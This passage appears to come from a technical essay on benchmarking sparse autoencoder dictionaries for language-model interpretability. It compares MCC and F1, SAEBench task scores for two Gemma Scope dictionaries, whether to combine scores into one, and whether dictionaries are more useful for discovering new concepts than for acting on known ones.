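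Chanin counts a task as successful if it tracks either MCC or F1, which is a generous standard because the two measures can favour different dictionaries. TPP with 500 deleted latents passes because its correlation with MCC is +0.60. But its correlation with F1 is −0.49, so choosing dictionaries by their TPP score would tend to select ones whose latents fire at the wrong times.

The audit doesn't report how strongly MCC and F1 correlate with each other, but its other results limit the possible range. If a third ranking has a correlation of *a* with one measure and *b* with the other, the correlation between the two measures can be at most

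$$ab + \sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}$$

For TPP with 500 deletions, this gives −0.29 + 0.70, or about +0.40. Replacing the plus sign with a minus gives a lower limit. For probing combinations of common features at *k* = 16, where the correlations are +0.87 and +0.51, that limit is about +0.02. The upper limit probably applies to the group of 15 dictionaries and the lower one to all 35, so the two don't quite make a single range. Still, they suggest that MCC and F1 agree weakly or moderately. Although both measures compare dictionaries with the true features, they may agree no better than the SAEBench measures did on the cross-architecture panel.

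Sparsity explains part of the conflict. A higher L0 raises recall but lowers precision, which eventually lowers F1 without lowering MCC.

Properties of the data can also make the measures disagree. When *SynthSAEBench* made the strength of each feature vary more, MCC rose and F1 fell for every architecture. Strong activations make a feature's direction easier to learn, but weak ones are hard to distinguish from overlap with other features. On this more variable data, the oldest design, which uses an L1 penalty, had the best MCC, although Matryoshka leads on both measures in the standard version.

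That lead limits the conflict between MCC and F1, since a researcher choosing an architecture would pick the same one by either measure. Both measures also get worse for Matching Pursuit as the features overlap more, even though its reconstructions improve. MCC and F1 can therefore agree on large differences between architectures but disagree on which sparsity is best. A dictionary made from the true features would score 1 on both, so they can conflict only over imperfect dictionaries, which include every dictionary trained so far.

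A single quality is harder to define for real language models because nobody knows their true features. A general factor might combine how accurate the latents' directions are with how accurately they fire, and different tasks could reasonably need different weightings of the two. Sparse probing can work despite extra firings, but a researcher who treats a latent's firing as a sign that a concept is present can't ignore them.

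### Whether to use a single score

Karvonen and colleagues reject a combined score because the measures differ in scale and noise, and because users want different things. Any set of weights would be arbitrary and could hide important trade-offs. The two Gemma Scope dictionaries that Chanin scored five times each show how much the weights can matter. The last column shows the gap between them divided by the smallest reliable gap for that score, which puts noisy and precise scores in comparable units.

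| Score | 16k latents | 65k latents | Leader and size of lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original probing, one latent | 0.756 | 0.722 | 16k by 1.0 |
| sae-probes, one latent | 0.763 | 0.763 | Tie |
| Automated interpretability | 0.820 | 0.839 | 65k by 1.2 |
| RAVEL disentangle | 0.696 | 0.706 | 65k by 2.5 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.287 | 0.174 | 16k by 3.6 |
| TPP, 10 latents | 0.037 | 0.025 | 16k by 0.3 |

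The narrower dictionary has the higher average over all six, in both raw scores and adjusted units. If we drop SCR and TPP, as Chanin recommends, the narrower one still leads very slightly in raw scores, but the wider one leads in adjusted units, and neither choice of units is wrong.

Factor analysis could derive the weights from the data, which would address the objection that they are arbitrary, but the result would depend on which scores were included. Of the 34 scores in the audit's Matryoshka panel, 14 are settings of SCR or TPP, so a factor based on all 34 could largely reflect what those two tests have in common.

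Averaging scores across tasks is still reasonable. If a general factor existed with loadings of 0.28, comparing two dictionaries on a single task would identify the better one 59% of the time, while comparing their averages over five tasks would do so about 69% of the time, because the errors and task-specific parts would partly cancel. That helps someone who wants a good all-round dictionary, but not someone who needs to remove one concept, since the cancelled parts include what makes a dictionary good at removal. Karvonen and colleagues are right about that second user whether or not a general factor exists.

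Chanin defines quality as alignment with meaningful features and treats each task as an imperfect measure of it, with some tasks more accurate than others. On this view, low correlations are a reason to improve the tasks. The best evidence is sae-probes, whose rankings with one or five latents were much more consistent between training seeds than those of the original probing test. Chanin expects the other tasks to improve too with more varied datasets, more reliable probes, and a way of choosing latents that can be repeated across training runs. He considers the benchmarking problem solvable.

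The assumption that repaired tasks would agree on which dictionaries are best is weak. Chanin requires scores on a good task to rise steadily with true quality, which presupposes that dictionaries can be ranked in a single order from worst to best, but MCC and F1 rank them differently. More datasets and better probes would reduce the error term in the one-factor model but leave the task-specific term unchanged, and nobody yet knows which term lowers the correlations more.

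Others judge dictionaries by what people can do with them. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, distinguish between acting on known concepts and discovering unknown ones. In detection, steering and unlearning, the researcher names the concept in advance, and simpler methods have often outperformed dictionaries. In discovery, the researcher uses the dictionary to find the concept. For example, a researcher might train a dictionary on news headlines, select the latents that best predict how many readers click, and ask a language model to describe them. Peng and colleagues report that this approach produced more statistically significant hypotheses than methods without a dictionary, and that people rated the hypotheses as more helpful.

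All the downstream tasks compared so far, from probing to steering, involve concepts that the evaluator chose beforehand. Even a strong general factor across them would therefore measure only how useful a dictionary is for acting on known concepts, and might not predict which dictionary is best for discovering new ones. Peng and colleagues point out that once researchers have found a promising concept, they can label texts for it directly and no longer need the latent. A latent for female words that doesn't fire on "Lily" could still lead someone to the idea that gender matters, but it would be a poor tool for removing gender. Precision matters more for discovery, because a latent that fires on all animals can't reveal that a language model is planning to rhyme with "rabbit". Wide dictionaries with many narrow latents might therefore be better for discovery than their SCR scores suggest,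 but this is a guess, since Peng and colleagues don't compare dictionaries.

They also acknowledge the possible reply that the most important problems involve known concepts. Google DeepMind's interpretability team seems to have given those problems considerable weight. According to Peng and colleagues, the team announced in 2025 that it would give sparse autoencoder research lower priority, after dictionaries lost to simple baselines on detection and steering. Chanin notes that the team's own report reached a similar conclusion on a safety-relevant probing task.

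That decision depended on how dictionaries compare with other methods, which correlations between tasks don't measure. Raising or lowering every dictionary's score on a task by 0.1 would leave all the rankings and correlations unchanged. The same dictionary could be the best on every task and still do worse than an ordinary classifier.
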